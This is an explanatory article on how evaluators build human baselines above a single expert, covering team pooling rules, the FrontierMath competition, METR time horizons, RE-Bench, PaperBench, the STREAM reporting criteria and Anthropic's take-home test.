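# Human baselines above the level of a single expert: teams, long time budgets and top performers

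## What a human baseline is and why a single expert stops being enough

A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task under stated conditions, which evaluators compare with an AI system's performance. It may be a score, such as the share of questions people answer correctly, or the time they need to finish a job. Evaluators collect baselines because a raw score is hard to interpret alone. If a system answers 60% of a biology test correctly, a reader cannot tell whether the questions are difficult for a professor or easy for a student. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, adds that without a comparison nobody can judge how worrying such a score is (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025).

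In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models, so readers could see little beyond a modest improvement. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added expert scores to the same chart. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three.

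A baseline can also be a distribution of scores instead of one number. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a large sample of adults the same tasks as the system and reporting the percentage of them it outperforms.

### The parts of a baseline

Whoever builds a baseline chooses the people who attempt the tasks, called baseliners, and decides how long they have, what they may use, how to pay them, how to combine their attempts, and how to compare the result with the system's.

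The choice of people can change the result a lot. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because their subject is general cognition. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. Results vary even among professionals. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code on a small set of METR's own coding problems.

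Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools. The evaluator must still decide what those shared conditions should be, and the result of the comparison can depend on that choice.

In an invented example, a test has 50 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, and an AI system answers 30 correctly. Ten biologists each take the test alone, with two hours, no internet access and a flat fee. They average 25 correct answers, so the system is above human level. In the table, one condition changes at a time.

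| What the evaluator changes | Human result (of 50) | Where the system's 30 falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | Above |
| People: ten specialists in the techniques tested | 33 | Below |
| Time: a full day instead of two hours | 30 | Equal |
| Tools: internet access | 31 | Below |
| Pay: a bonus for each correct answer | 27 | Above |
| Combination: a question counts if any of the ten solved it | 44 | Below |
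| Comparison: the best of the ten instead of the average | 34 | Below |

The system's answers are identical in every row. "Human level" is therefore an incomplete claim until the evaluator adds which humans, working how.

Evaluators can also run a system several times and keep the best result. This is called best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts, or usually pass@k for pass/fail tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time therefore has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five tries. The gain is smaller when attempts fail for the same reason, and it is useful in practice only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. The same arithmetic applies to taking the best result from ten biologists.

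Best-of-k is one form of elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance out of a system or person in a test. For a system, this can involve better prompts, extra tools, more computing time, or a scaffold (software that lets a model act in steps and use tools). McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work in which individual techniques of this kind raised a model's benchmark score enough to rival that of a significantly larger model. For people, elicitation means providing adequate time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard.

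Some baselines use time instead of scores. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues timed baseliners on 148 of their 169 tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that a few very slow attempts distort less. For the other 21 tasks they relied on researchers' estimates. They then ran each AI system about eight times per task and fitted a curve to its successes:

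p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the system succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the system runs. According to METR, systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the systems complete.

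The fitted horizon also depends heavily on which people are timed. If every human time were three times longer, the horizon would be three times longer too, with no change in the system. Kwa and colleagues saw a similar effect in their coding problems, where the AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. Smaller decisions about how to calculate the human times matter as well. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that using an ordinary arithmetic mean would raise the average human times by about 25%. The calculation also leaves out failed attempts, and treating a failure after X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours would raise the time estimates further.

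### What happens once systems pass the bar

An average-expert baseline distinguishes between systems only while some of them score below it. Once they all score above it, "better than an expert" describes every system, whether its lead is small or enormous.

Biology tests have reached this point. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on four sets of expert-level questions and placed it in the 100th percentile of human experts on all four. Earlier OpenAI models had already reached that percentile on one of them, a 96-question test of knowledge that SecureBio attributes to a handful of world-class experts. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on that test and the older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% after a correction for refused questions, a difference that the percentile doesn't show. The percentile is also a weaker comparison with people than it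 looks, because SecureBio often assigned experts only a subset of the questions. The one expert whom GPT-5.5 did not outperform on the 96-question test had answered only two questions.

Time-based measures also have a ceiling. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's next round of measurements, and the second half of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes new tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Those durations are estimates, however, and METR had conceded in January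 that most of the longer tasks in its earlier suite had no human baseline, so a systematic error in the estimates could distort its picture of how fast AI progress was accelerating in 2025.

Evaluators can raise a human baseline above the level of a single expert by combining several specialists into a team, giving experts days to work with tools and preparation, or counting only the top performers. Each method measures something different. A team covers more fields than any one member can. A longer time budget lets people test ideas and correct mistakes. A top-performer baseline depends on a few individuals, so their luck affects the result. Burnell and colleagues mention the highest score in a human sample as a stricter test than the 99th percentile, but caution that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

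Dangerous-capability testing asks whether a system could help somebody cause serious harm. The right human baseline for it depends on the threat model, an account of who could cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which a small group with at most undergraduate science training and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen. This group has no expert, so a system that matches one expert's laboratory advice is already a concern, and a single-expert baseline is appropriate. If the threat is a well-funded group that employs several specialists for months, the informative comparison is with a team that has time and equipment. Such a group already has the expertise, and a system that beats one virologist over an afternoon may add little to what its specialists can do together. Similarly, METR notes that most ordinary work tasks that take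 people months require collaboration, and its test suite had none that did. Evaluators are also concerned about skilled users. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.5's potential to help expert actors plan remained "a critical biosecurity consideration", even though its human comparisons were with individuals.

### Weaknesses in published baselines

A baseline above the level of a single expert is only as reliable as the study behind it, and ordinary baselines have a poor record. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, running and reporting baselines. They condensed it into a checklist and used it to review 115 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose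 models behind current AI systems. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and systems, despite frequent claims of "super-human" performance. In the lay summary, they call most of the comparisons not very trustworthy. Many studies use too few people or give people and systems effectively different tasks.

A small sample can leave a baseline too uncertain to support a comparison. McCaslin and colleagues include a specimen report with invented figures, in which 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A system that scored 70% would look eight points better than the experts, but their true average could plausibly be just as high. Halving the interval would take roughly four times as many experts, because its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Wei and colleagues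 recommend doing a power calculation before the study to work out how many participants it needs to detect a difference of a given size.

Recruitment is another source of error. People recruited from one research group may share the same training and the same gaps. The word "expert" is also imprecise, and a baseline of biology PhDs may include few people who have ever used the relevant technique. McCaslin and colleagues criticize reports that place a model "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise.

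Evaluators sometimes shorten or modify the human version of a test to save money, so humans and models end up doing unequal tasks. Even Reed and colleagues' improved chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a mismatch, which they disclose. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, the experts had to identify every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. Two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, both scored 59% in the easier format, but 35% and 44% respectively when SecureBio tested them in the harder one. The question sets also differed slightly, so format may not explain the whole drop, but comparing experts in the harder format with a model in the easier one plainly favours the model.

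### The STREAM reporting rules

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for model reports, the documents in which developers describe the safety testing of a new model. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies and arrived at 28 criteria. The criteria on human baselines set a minimum for partial compliance and require further details for full credit.

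| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number of people and their qualifications; for experts, their specific field and their education or experience | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely sampling bias |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty measures, reasons for the choice of statistics, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
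| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated people, time actually spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |

Developers must put all this in the model report, even if somebody else ran the baseline and described it elsewhere. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer can fully comply with a weak baseline if the report gives readers enough information to see that it is weak. The *Issue Brief* on biological safety evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives similar advice on describing participants' expertise in biology.

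The rules on conditions exist because evaluators can fail to elicit the full abilities of both models and people. If they make too little effort with a model, they underestimate what it can do and so understate the danger. If they make too little effort with people, the baseline is artificially low, the model clears it easily, and the report may overstate the model's risk. A low baseline is less useful for safety work, even though it can look cautious, because harmless systems also clear it and evaluators then can't use it to recognize a dangerous one. McCaslin and colleagues want reporting that guards against both excessive and insufficient caution.

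They also allow developers to omit a human baseline, with a justification. Cost, law or safety may make one infeasible, or earlier models may have scored so far above experts that another expert score would not help readers interpret the result. The developer must then offer a different reference point, such as thresholds set by a panel of specialists or, for models behind the frontier, the score of a more capable model. Comparing models with each other risks what McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting", where each new model looks unremarkable beside the last, however capable both have become. Human performance is a steadier reference, so developers have good reason to look for a stronger human baseline before giving up on one.

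## Combining several experts into one team score

In a pooled team, people work alone, without ever meeting, and the evaluator uses a rule to combine their answers into a team score. In an interacting team, people work on the task together and submit one answer, so the score includes any gains or losses from discussion. Pooling is easier to organise. The choice of rule can affect the score more than the choice of experts, and an evaluator can apply several rules to the same set of answers.

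### Four pooling rules

Suppose three experts attempt five questions. Ana solves questions 1, 2 and 3, Ben solves 1 and 2, and Chloe solves 1 and 4. Nobody solves question 5. Depending on the rule for combining their results, the team scores 40%, 47%, 60% or 80%.

The average is 47%, which estimates what one expert drawn from the same pool would score. It is the only one of the four rules whose expected value doesn't depend on whether the experts fail on the same questions, though such overlap does affect its margin of error.

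Under the best-member rule, the team's score is Ana's 60%. If the evaluator picks Ana because of her score on this same test, some of her lead may be luck, and that risk grows with the number of people tested.

The union score is 80%, because at least one of the three solved four of the five questions. The standard formula for it comes from psychology. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, wanted to know how often a group would solve a puzzle if its members gained nothing from each other's company. A group of k people then succeeds whenever it contains at least one person who can solve the puzzle alone:

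P(team) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the best-of-k formula with people in place of repeated runs, and it likewise assumes that they succeed or fail independently. In addition, p, one person's chance of success, must be for a single problem, as Lorge and Solomon specify. On a test with one problem that everybody solves and one that nobody solves, the average p is 50%. With that average, the formula gives eight people a union score of 99.6%, but their actual score is 50%.

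Guessing also inflates a union. If eight people guess at random on a question with four options, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them gets it right.

Under a majority vote the team scores 40%, less than the average, because more than half the members solved only questions 1 and 2. The classic result in favour of voting is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It concerns a question with two possible answers and an odd number k of voters, each of whom is right with probability p:

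P(majority right) = Σ C(k, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(k − i), summed from i = (k + 1)/2 to k

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i voters are right. If p is 0.6, a majority of five voters is right 68% of the time and a majority of nine 73%, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is 0.4, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single voter. The theorem also assumes that the voters err independently. If nine people learned the same mistake from the same textbook, their majority is no more likely to be right than any one of them.

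Voting can work on open-ended questions even when most people are wrong, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another and the right answer can still be the most common. Evaluators can take the most common answer or give more weight to answers that people rank highly. Consensus baselines in biology tests use the same idea.

### The FrontierMath competition

The best-documented team baseline in mathematics mixes both kinds of team. On 30 March 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to measure human performance on its FrontierMath benchmark. The benchmark has roughly 300 problems, ranging from upper-undergraduate work to problems that Fields medallists find hard. About forty people took part. Applicants had to show exceptional ability, for example through a PhD or a very strong record in undergraduate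 competitions. Epoch divided them into eight teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The teams could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

Seven of the problems were general and within reach of a strong undergraduate. The other 16 were research-level problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch chose to suit the experts taking part. Epoch wanted to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, in which it considered AI systems already superhuman. It dropped an eighth general problem after discovering that a participant had written it.

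Teams earned two points for each advanced problem they solved, one for each general problem, and an extra point for each of the five subject categories in which they solved at least one problem. Epoch gave prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 for the first three places and $150 to everyone else. Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, had promised a $10,000 prize pool, which fits those amounts if each member of a winning team received the full prize.

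The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Together they solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved 22% in one attempt, or five problems, all of which at least one team had also solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five in preliminary tests. o4-mini-medium therefore scored above the average team, below the best team and well below the teams' combined score. With only 23 problems, its lead over the average team is less than one problem, and Epoch called the two "roughly on par".

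The Lorge–Solomon formula assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently. With p = 0.19 and k = 8, it predicts a union of 1 − 0.81^8, or about 81%. (Under the same assumptions, a strict majority of the teams would solve less than 1% of the problems.) The actual union was 35%, or 8 of the 23 problems, so the teams mostly failed on the same problems. The average score implies that, on average, about half of the teams solved each of those 8 problems. The test therefore seems to consist of a group of problems within the teams' reach and a larger group out of reach, rather than 23 problems that each team had a 19% chance of solving.

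Epoch also reported results for the eight problems that needed only an undergraduate background. The average team solved about half of them, and at least one team solved six (75%), so the teams together solved only two of the other 15 problems. Adding more teams of the same kind would probably have raised the union only slightly.

Missing specialists are plausibly part of the explanation. Epoch would have preferred teams of experts only, but undergraduates made up about half of most teams, and none of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced subjects. Nearly all participants came from the Boston area, where few mathematicians specialise in analysis. Limited time may also have mattered. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, while a team of five had about one person-hour per problem.

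A third possible cause is errors in the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, but the competition used the old version. If a problem's official answer is wrong, teams that solve it correctly get no credit, and the results look as though every team failed. Teams may have correctly solved some of the 15 problems counted as unsolved, which would make the 35% too low.

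Epoch then tried to turn the competition results into a baseline for the whole benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the benchmark, so the competition was harder. Reweighting the results by difficulty raised the team average to about 30% and the union to 52%. Epoch settled on a human baseline "somewhere between 30-50%", though it doubted the adjustment, with good reason. The same weights would give o4-mini-medium about 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%. The easier problems in the competition may have been easier than others at the same official level, which would inflate the human figures too.

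Later systems made the width of that range less important. On the uncorrected benchmark, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had access to and 42% of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on Tier 4, a separate, harder set of problems that the competition did not include.

### Matching the number of attempts

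The union of eight teams counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. Comparing it with one run of a system favours the humans, who get eight attempts at each problem. Epoch AI recognised this and described the union as something like a pass@8 for people, compared with a pass@1 for o4-mini-medium. The team average understates human performance, because it penalises people for the gaps in each team's expertise. Epoch AI placed fair human performance on the competition problems between the two figures, at around 20–30%.

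The simplest way to match the number of attempts is to give the system eight runs as well and count every problem it solves at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports how repeated runs change a score, using 32 runs of GPT-5 on the benchmark. The last column of the table applies the Lorge–Solomon formula to the single-run score of 29%.

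| Runs | Problems GPT-5 solved at least once | Prediction if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 32 | 46% | over 99% |

GPT-5's runs overlapped even more than the human teams did. Combining eight runs multiplied its score by about 1.5, while combining eight teams multiplied the human score by 1.8, though on different problems. Epoch ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them. Twenty runs of o4-mini together solved 33% of the benchmark, well above the 19% that o4-mini-medium scored in a single evaluation. A fair opponent for the union of eight teams would therefore probably have scored more than 22% on the competition problems, and might have come close to 35%.

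Adding different solvers raises a union score more than repeating runs of the same one. Together, all the models and runs that Epoch had collected solved 57% of the FrontierMath problems. GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that nothing else had solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent contributed 14. ChatGPT Agent was the only system that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure knowledge. Adding a specialist in a missing field should help a human team for the same reason.

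Evaluators can also calculate a human score for fewer attempts. If c of n teams solved a problem, the chance that a random selection of k teams includes at least one that solved it is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). For a problem that four of the eight teams solved, a random pair has a 79% chance. Averaging this chance over all problems gives a human score for any k from one to eight, which can be compared with the system's score for the same k. This comparison equalises the number of attempts but not the time spent on each. A team of four or five people spent up to 4.5 hours on one attempt, while o4-mini-medium spent about 5 to 20 minutes on each problem.

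### Pooled diagnoses

Real groups have to decide which answer to use, and a union score leaves out that difficulty. Research on medical diagnosis measures how much of the benefit remains when a rule selects the answer without access to the correct diagnosis.

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on written cases. The 2,069 users had worked alone, each submitting a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Barnett and colleagues pooled the lists by weighting each user's first diagnosis 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then adding up the weights for each diagnosis. The group's answer was the three diagnoses with the highest totals, and it counted as correct if it included the case's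 intended diagnosis. Individuals also had three diagnoses each, so groups did not benefit from longer lists.

Individual doctors were right in 62.5% of cases. Groups of two reached about 75%, groups of five about 80% and groups of nine 85.6%. Adding a second doctor raised accuracy by 12.5 points, while going from five doctors to nine added only about five. If two doctors erred independently, at least one would be right in 86% of cases, but pairs scored well below that ceiling. The shortfall comes partly from shared errors and partly from the pooled list, which has to leave some diagnoses out.

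The weighting of each user's diagnoses also affected accuracy. When the group could name only one diagnosis, groups of nine were right 70.3% of the time with the ranked weights, but 62.3% of the time when every diagnosis on a user's list counted equally. An evaluator who reports only that "nine physicians reached consensus" omits the weighting, which changed accuracy by eight percentage points here.

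In the result most relevant to expert baselines, groups of doctors from other fields beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. The specialists scored 66.3%, pairs of non-specialists 77.7% and groups of nine 85.5%. The comparison included only 54 specialists and 166 cases, and individual non-specialists scored 63.9%, almost as high as the specialists, so the specialist baseline was low. Trainees also made up nearly 80% of the users, and written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic.

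*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a larger analysis of the same platform, pooled 40,762 physician diagnoses of 2,133 cases and again found that each additional physician helped less than the one before. It also found that adding one of the two best language models tested, both from around 2024, improved a group more than adding another physician, because the models and the physicians made different mistakes.

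### Teams that work together

People who talk to each other can divide up the work, correct one another and combine ideas that none of them could have used alone. They can also waste time, defer to the wrong person or stop trying. In the social psychologist Ivan Steiner's model, a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process loss, which covers failures of coordination and motivation. Potential productivity depends on what the members know and what the task requires.

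The Lorge–Solomon formula gives a benchmark for that potential, and Hoppe used it this way in two experiments in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*. The formula also explains how groups can look clever even when discussion doesn't help them. Psychologists often cited a 1932 experiment by Marjorie Shaw as proof that groups solve problems better. In it, 21 students worked alone and 20 worked in five groups of four on two river-crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and individuals in 5 of 63.

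When Lorge and Solomon reanalysed the data, the formula accounted for much of this gap. On one river-crossing puzzle, 14% of individuals succeeded, so the formula predicted a 46% success rate for groups of four, and the actual rate was 60%. On the Tower of Hanoi, the formula predicted 33% and the groups managed 40%. With only five groups, chance could easily explain both differences. On the other river-crossing puzzle, none of the 21 individuals succeeded but three of the five groups did, which the formula could not explain.

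Lorge and Solomon answered this by dividing a puzzle into stages. If one member can find the first step and another can finish from there, the group can succeed even if no member could solve the whole puzzle alone. For independent stages, the formula applies to each stage separately and the results multiply. They showed that plausible abilities could reproduce Shaw's numbers. If 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither, then a group of four succeeds 61% of the time. They chose those percentages to fit the data, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible. Their model does show how an interacting team can exceed its own union score on a problem whose parts need different people.

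It is less clear whether groups regularly beat their best member. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, an experiment on working out a rule from evidence, groups given plenty of evidence and time performed as well as the best individuals. The groups produced hypotheses that no member had proposed alone, but very few were correct. Matching the best individual is still useful, because a group often doesn't know in advance who that is.

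Discussion works worst when each member knows something important that the others don't. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave groups a choice between candidates and distributed the facts unevenly. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates the design with three members and two candidates. All three members know the same three points for candidate B and one point for candidate A, and each knows a further point for A that the others don't. Each member therefore sees three points for B and two for A, although the group as a whole has four for A and three for B. In the study, groups chose the better candidate 83% of the time when every member had all the information. When the information was split up, they usually chose the candidate that their shared facts favoured, because they spent most of the discussion on what everyone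 already knew.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same imbalance in three-person groups that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of unshared information that the groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions. An AI evaluator who recruits a virologist, an engineer and a statistician because they know different things may therefore get a team that spends its time discussing what all three already know.

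Some of the loss depends on how the evaluator sets up the team. In a murder-mystery experiment reported in *Group composition and decision making* (Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale), groups of strangers did best when everybody had the same clues, while groups with members who knew each other did best when key clues were split among them. Teams that an evaluator assembles for the day, as Epoch did, may therefore do worse than the same specialists would as colleagues. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists overloaded memory and biased recall among the causes of the problem, and shared written notes should reduce both. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook less when they believe the task has a demonstrably correct answer, which a FrontierMath problem has but an assessment of a laboratory plan often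 lacks.

Go provides an early example of an interacting team as the human baseline. In May 2017, at an event in Wuzhen, China, five Chinese professionals played as a team against AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, consulting on their moves, and lost. All five could see the whole board, but they had to agree on each move. One exhibition game cannot show how much of the loss came from having to agree and how much from AlphaGo's stronger play.

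### Choosing a rule

The right rule follows from what the evaluator wants to claim about the system.

| Question | Human score | Matching score for the system |
|---|---|---|
| How does a typical expert or team perform? | Average | Average of single attempts |
| How does the strongest available person perform? | Best member, identified on separate questions | Average of single attempts |
| How accurate is a group that must commit to an answer without conferring? | Majority or weighted vote | The same vote over an equal number of runs |
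| Which problems can anybody in the group solve? | Union | Best-of-k with an equal number of attempts |
| What can colleagues achieve together? | Interacting team | One final answer, with comparable time and tools |

In dangerous-capability tests, the choice between a union and a vote depends on whether the people in the threat model could recognise a success. A group of hackers can run eight candidate exploits and keep the one that works, so a union score reflects their ability fairly well. But a group with eight different laboratory protocols may need weeks of work to find out which is right, so a union score would overstate what it can do.

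Evaluators who pool separate attempts can choose how to combine them after the results are in. Epoch published the competition results in a spreadsheet, and with a record of who solved which problem, other researchers can calculate the average, the best team's score, the union or the score for any smaller number of teams. A team that works together produces only a joint answer, so the evaluator also has to test comparable people working alone to learn whether discussion helped.

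## Giving experts days, tools and preparation

An evaluator can also raise the human baseline without adding people, by giving each expert more time, better tools or a chance to prepare. These conditions affect the size of the gap between people and a system, and on some tests the time limit alone determines which is ahead.

### Score–time curves

A score–time curve plots performance against the time spent on an attempt. The curves for people and AI systems often have different shapes. An AI system produces work within minutes and may soon stop improving. A person may spend the first hours reading, without producing anything to score, and then improve for days. If the two curves cross, the time limit determines whether the person or the system scores higher.

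In an invented example, a system scores 30 + 4·log₂(t) points after t hours and an expert scores 12·log₂(t). Each doubling of the time adds 4 points to the system's score and 12 to the expert's.

| Time limit | System | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 34 | 12 |
| 8 hours | 42 | 36 |
| 32 hours | 50 | 60 |

The curves cross at 2^(30/8), or about 13 hours. If a better prompt adds 8 points to the system's score at every time limit, the crossing moves to about 27 hours. A modest improvement in the system can therefore double the time people need to catch up, so a claim that people overtake AI after a certain number of hours can go out of date quickly.

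Evaluators can draw the curve by giving different people different time limits, or by saving snapshots of the work during one long attempt. Snapshots are cheaper, because one attempt supplies every point, but they tend to understate what people can do in a short time. Someone with four weeks can start by reading carefully, while the same person with a two-hour deadline would try to hand in something usable.

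People may not use all the time they are given. In METR's time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. The baseliners' own time horizon, calculated in the same way as for AI systems, was only about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because their pay scheme gave people a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a task with better expected earnings.

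### Eight-hour attempts on RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, compares people and AI agents over a full working day on seven machine-learning engineering tasks. In one, the participant speeds up a script for fine-tuning a language model without changing what the script does. In another, the participant tries to restore the performance of a model that has had part of its internal data scrambled. In a third, the participant predicts the best settings for a large training run from the results of much smaller ones.

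The experts had eight hours, instructions to score as high as possible, and access to AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised the human scores. For their time-horizon calculations, they averaged the scores of people who had worked for seven to nine hours and counted a system as successful if it reached that average. The agents of the time outscored people on short time budgets but fell behind on longer ones.

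Because the experts on RE-Bench stopped after about eight hours, a 32-hour human score has to combine several attempts, for instance by taking the best of four. This best-of-k score may be higher or lower than the score of one person working for the same total time. In the invented example above, an expert averages 36 points after eight hours and 60 after 32. If eight-hour scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four attempts averages about 46 points when the standard deviation is 10 points and about 62 when it is 25.

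The two scores also reflect different abilities. Four people must each read the instructions and set up their tools, but they may try four different ideas. One person does this setup once and can build on the first day's work during the next three. Four short attempts are a poor substitute for a long one when progress depends on earlier results, as it does in most research.

The early RE-Bench results describe systems from 2024. The time horizons of leading systems have since come close to 16 hours, which is the ceiling of METR's task suite and twice the eight hours at which METR rates the RE-Bench tasks. This evidence is indirect because a time horizon is an average over many tasks, but an expert's eight-hour attempt is probably no longer a demanding baseline for engineering work that a computer can score.

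### Two days on PaperBench

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed individuals for much longer in *PaperBench*. Their participants had to reproduce the results of a recent machine-learning paper from scratch, without looking at the original code. Each submission's score is the weighted share of a detailed checklist that it satisfies.

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, and screened them with a technical test. They collected three independent attempts at each of four papers, and assigned participants to the papers those participants felt most confident about. Participants worked part-time over four weeks. They generally had the same kind of graphics processor as the AI agents, and could use assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. After one week, Starace and colleagues graded the attempts and extended only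 the best one for each paper.

For comparison, OpenAI's o1 ran for 36 hours with a scaffold that prevented it from finishing early. It led at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. People started slowly and moved ahead after 24 hours. The human attempt at one paper ended at 24 hours. On the other three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%.

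This comparison favours the people because it takes the best of three human attempts but averages three runs of o1. The spread of o1's scores on the full benchmark suggests that taking its best run on each paper would add roughly five points, a third of the gap, if its results on different papers varied independently.

The 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended, such as overnight, so they represent less than 48 hours of expert labour. They exclude the work of the two people per paper whose attempts ended after a week, though an evaluator still has to pay for it. But the later points on the human curve come from individuals who kept improving the same piece of work, and a combination of short attempts can't measure that sustained improvement.

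Because the early agents stopped improving so soon, *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports capping agents at one hour on a reduced version of PaperBench to save money. The cap was reasonable for those agents, but it would hide the later progress of a system that can work productively all day.

Newer systems score much higher. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) tested an agent called AiScientist on PaperBench. On one of the 20 papers, it scored 56.6% and 61.1% in two sets of tests. The experts' 41.4% is an average over three papers, and papers differ in difficulty, so results on one paper can't establish that AiScientist beats the experts. These scores do suggest that the 2025 result no longer describes the best systems.

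### Anthropic's take-home test

The AI company Anthropic has given job applicants the same kind of timed task since early 2024, and more than 1,000 people have completed it. Applicants, who may use AI tools, receive a program for a simulated computer chip and try to make it run in as few clock cycles as possible. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume) describes how Anthropic's successive Claude models caught up with the applicants.

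The original time limit was four hours. By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a new version of the test there. He also cut the limit to two hours, mainly because four-hour tests were hard to schedule.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark of the new version in under an hour. It then stopped because it concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory speed made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a way around the memory problem and, by the two-hour mark, matched the best result a person had achieved in that time. The hint makes this comparison unequal, but Anthropic then tested the model in a harness, software that keeps a model working on a problem for longer,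 and found that it could beat people in two hours.

Hume published the following cycle counts, in which lower is better. The starting figure comes from documentation of the test on Mintlify.

| Attempt | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Starting code for the two-hour version | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in the harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session (about equal to the best person in two hours) | 1,790 |
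| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
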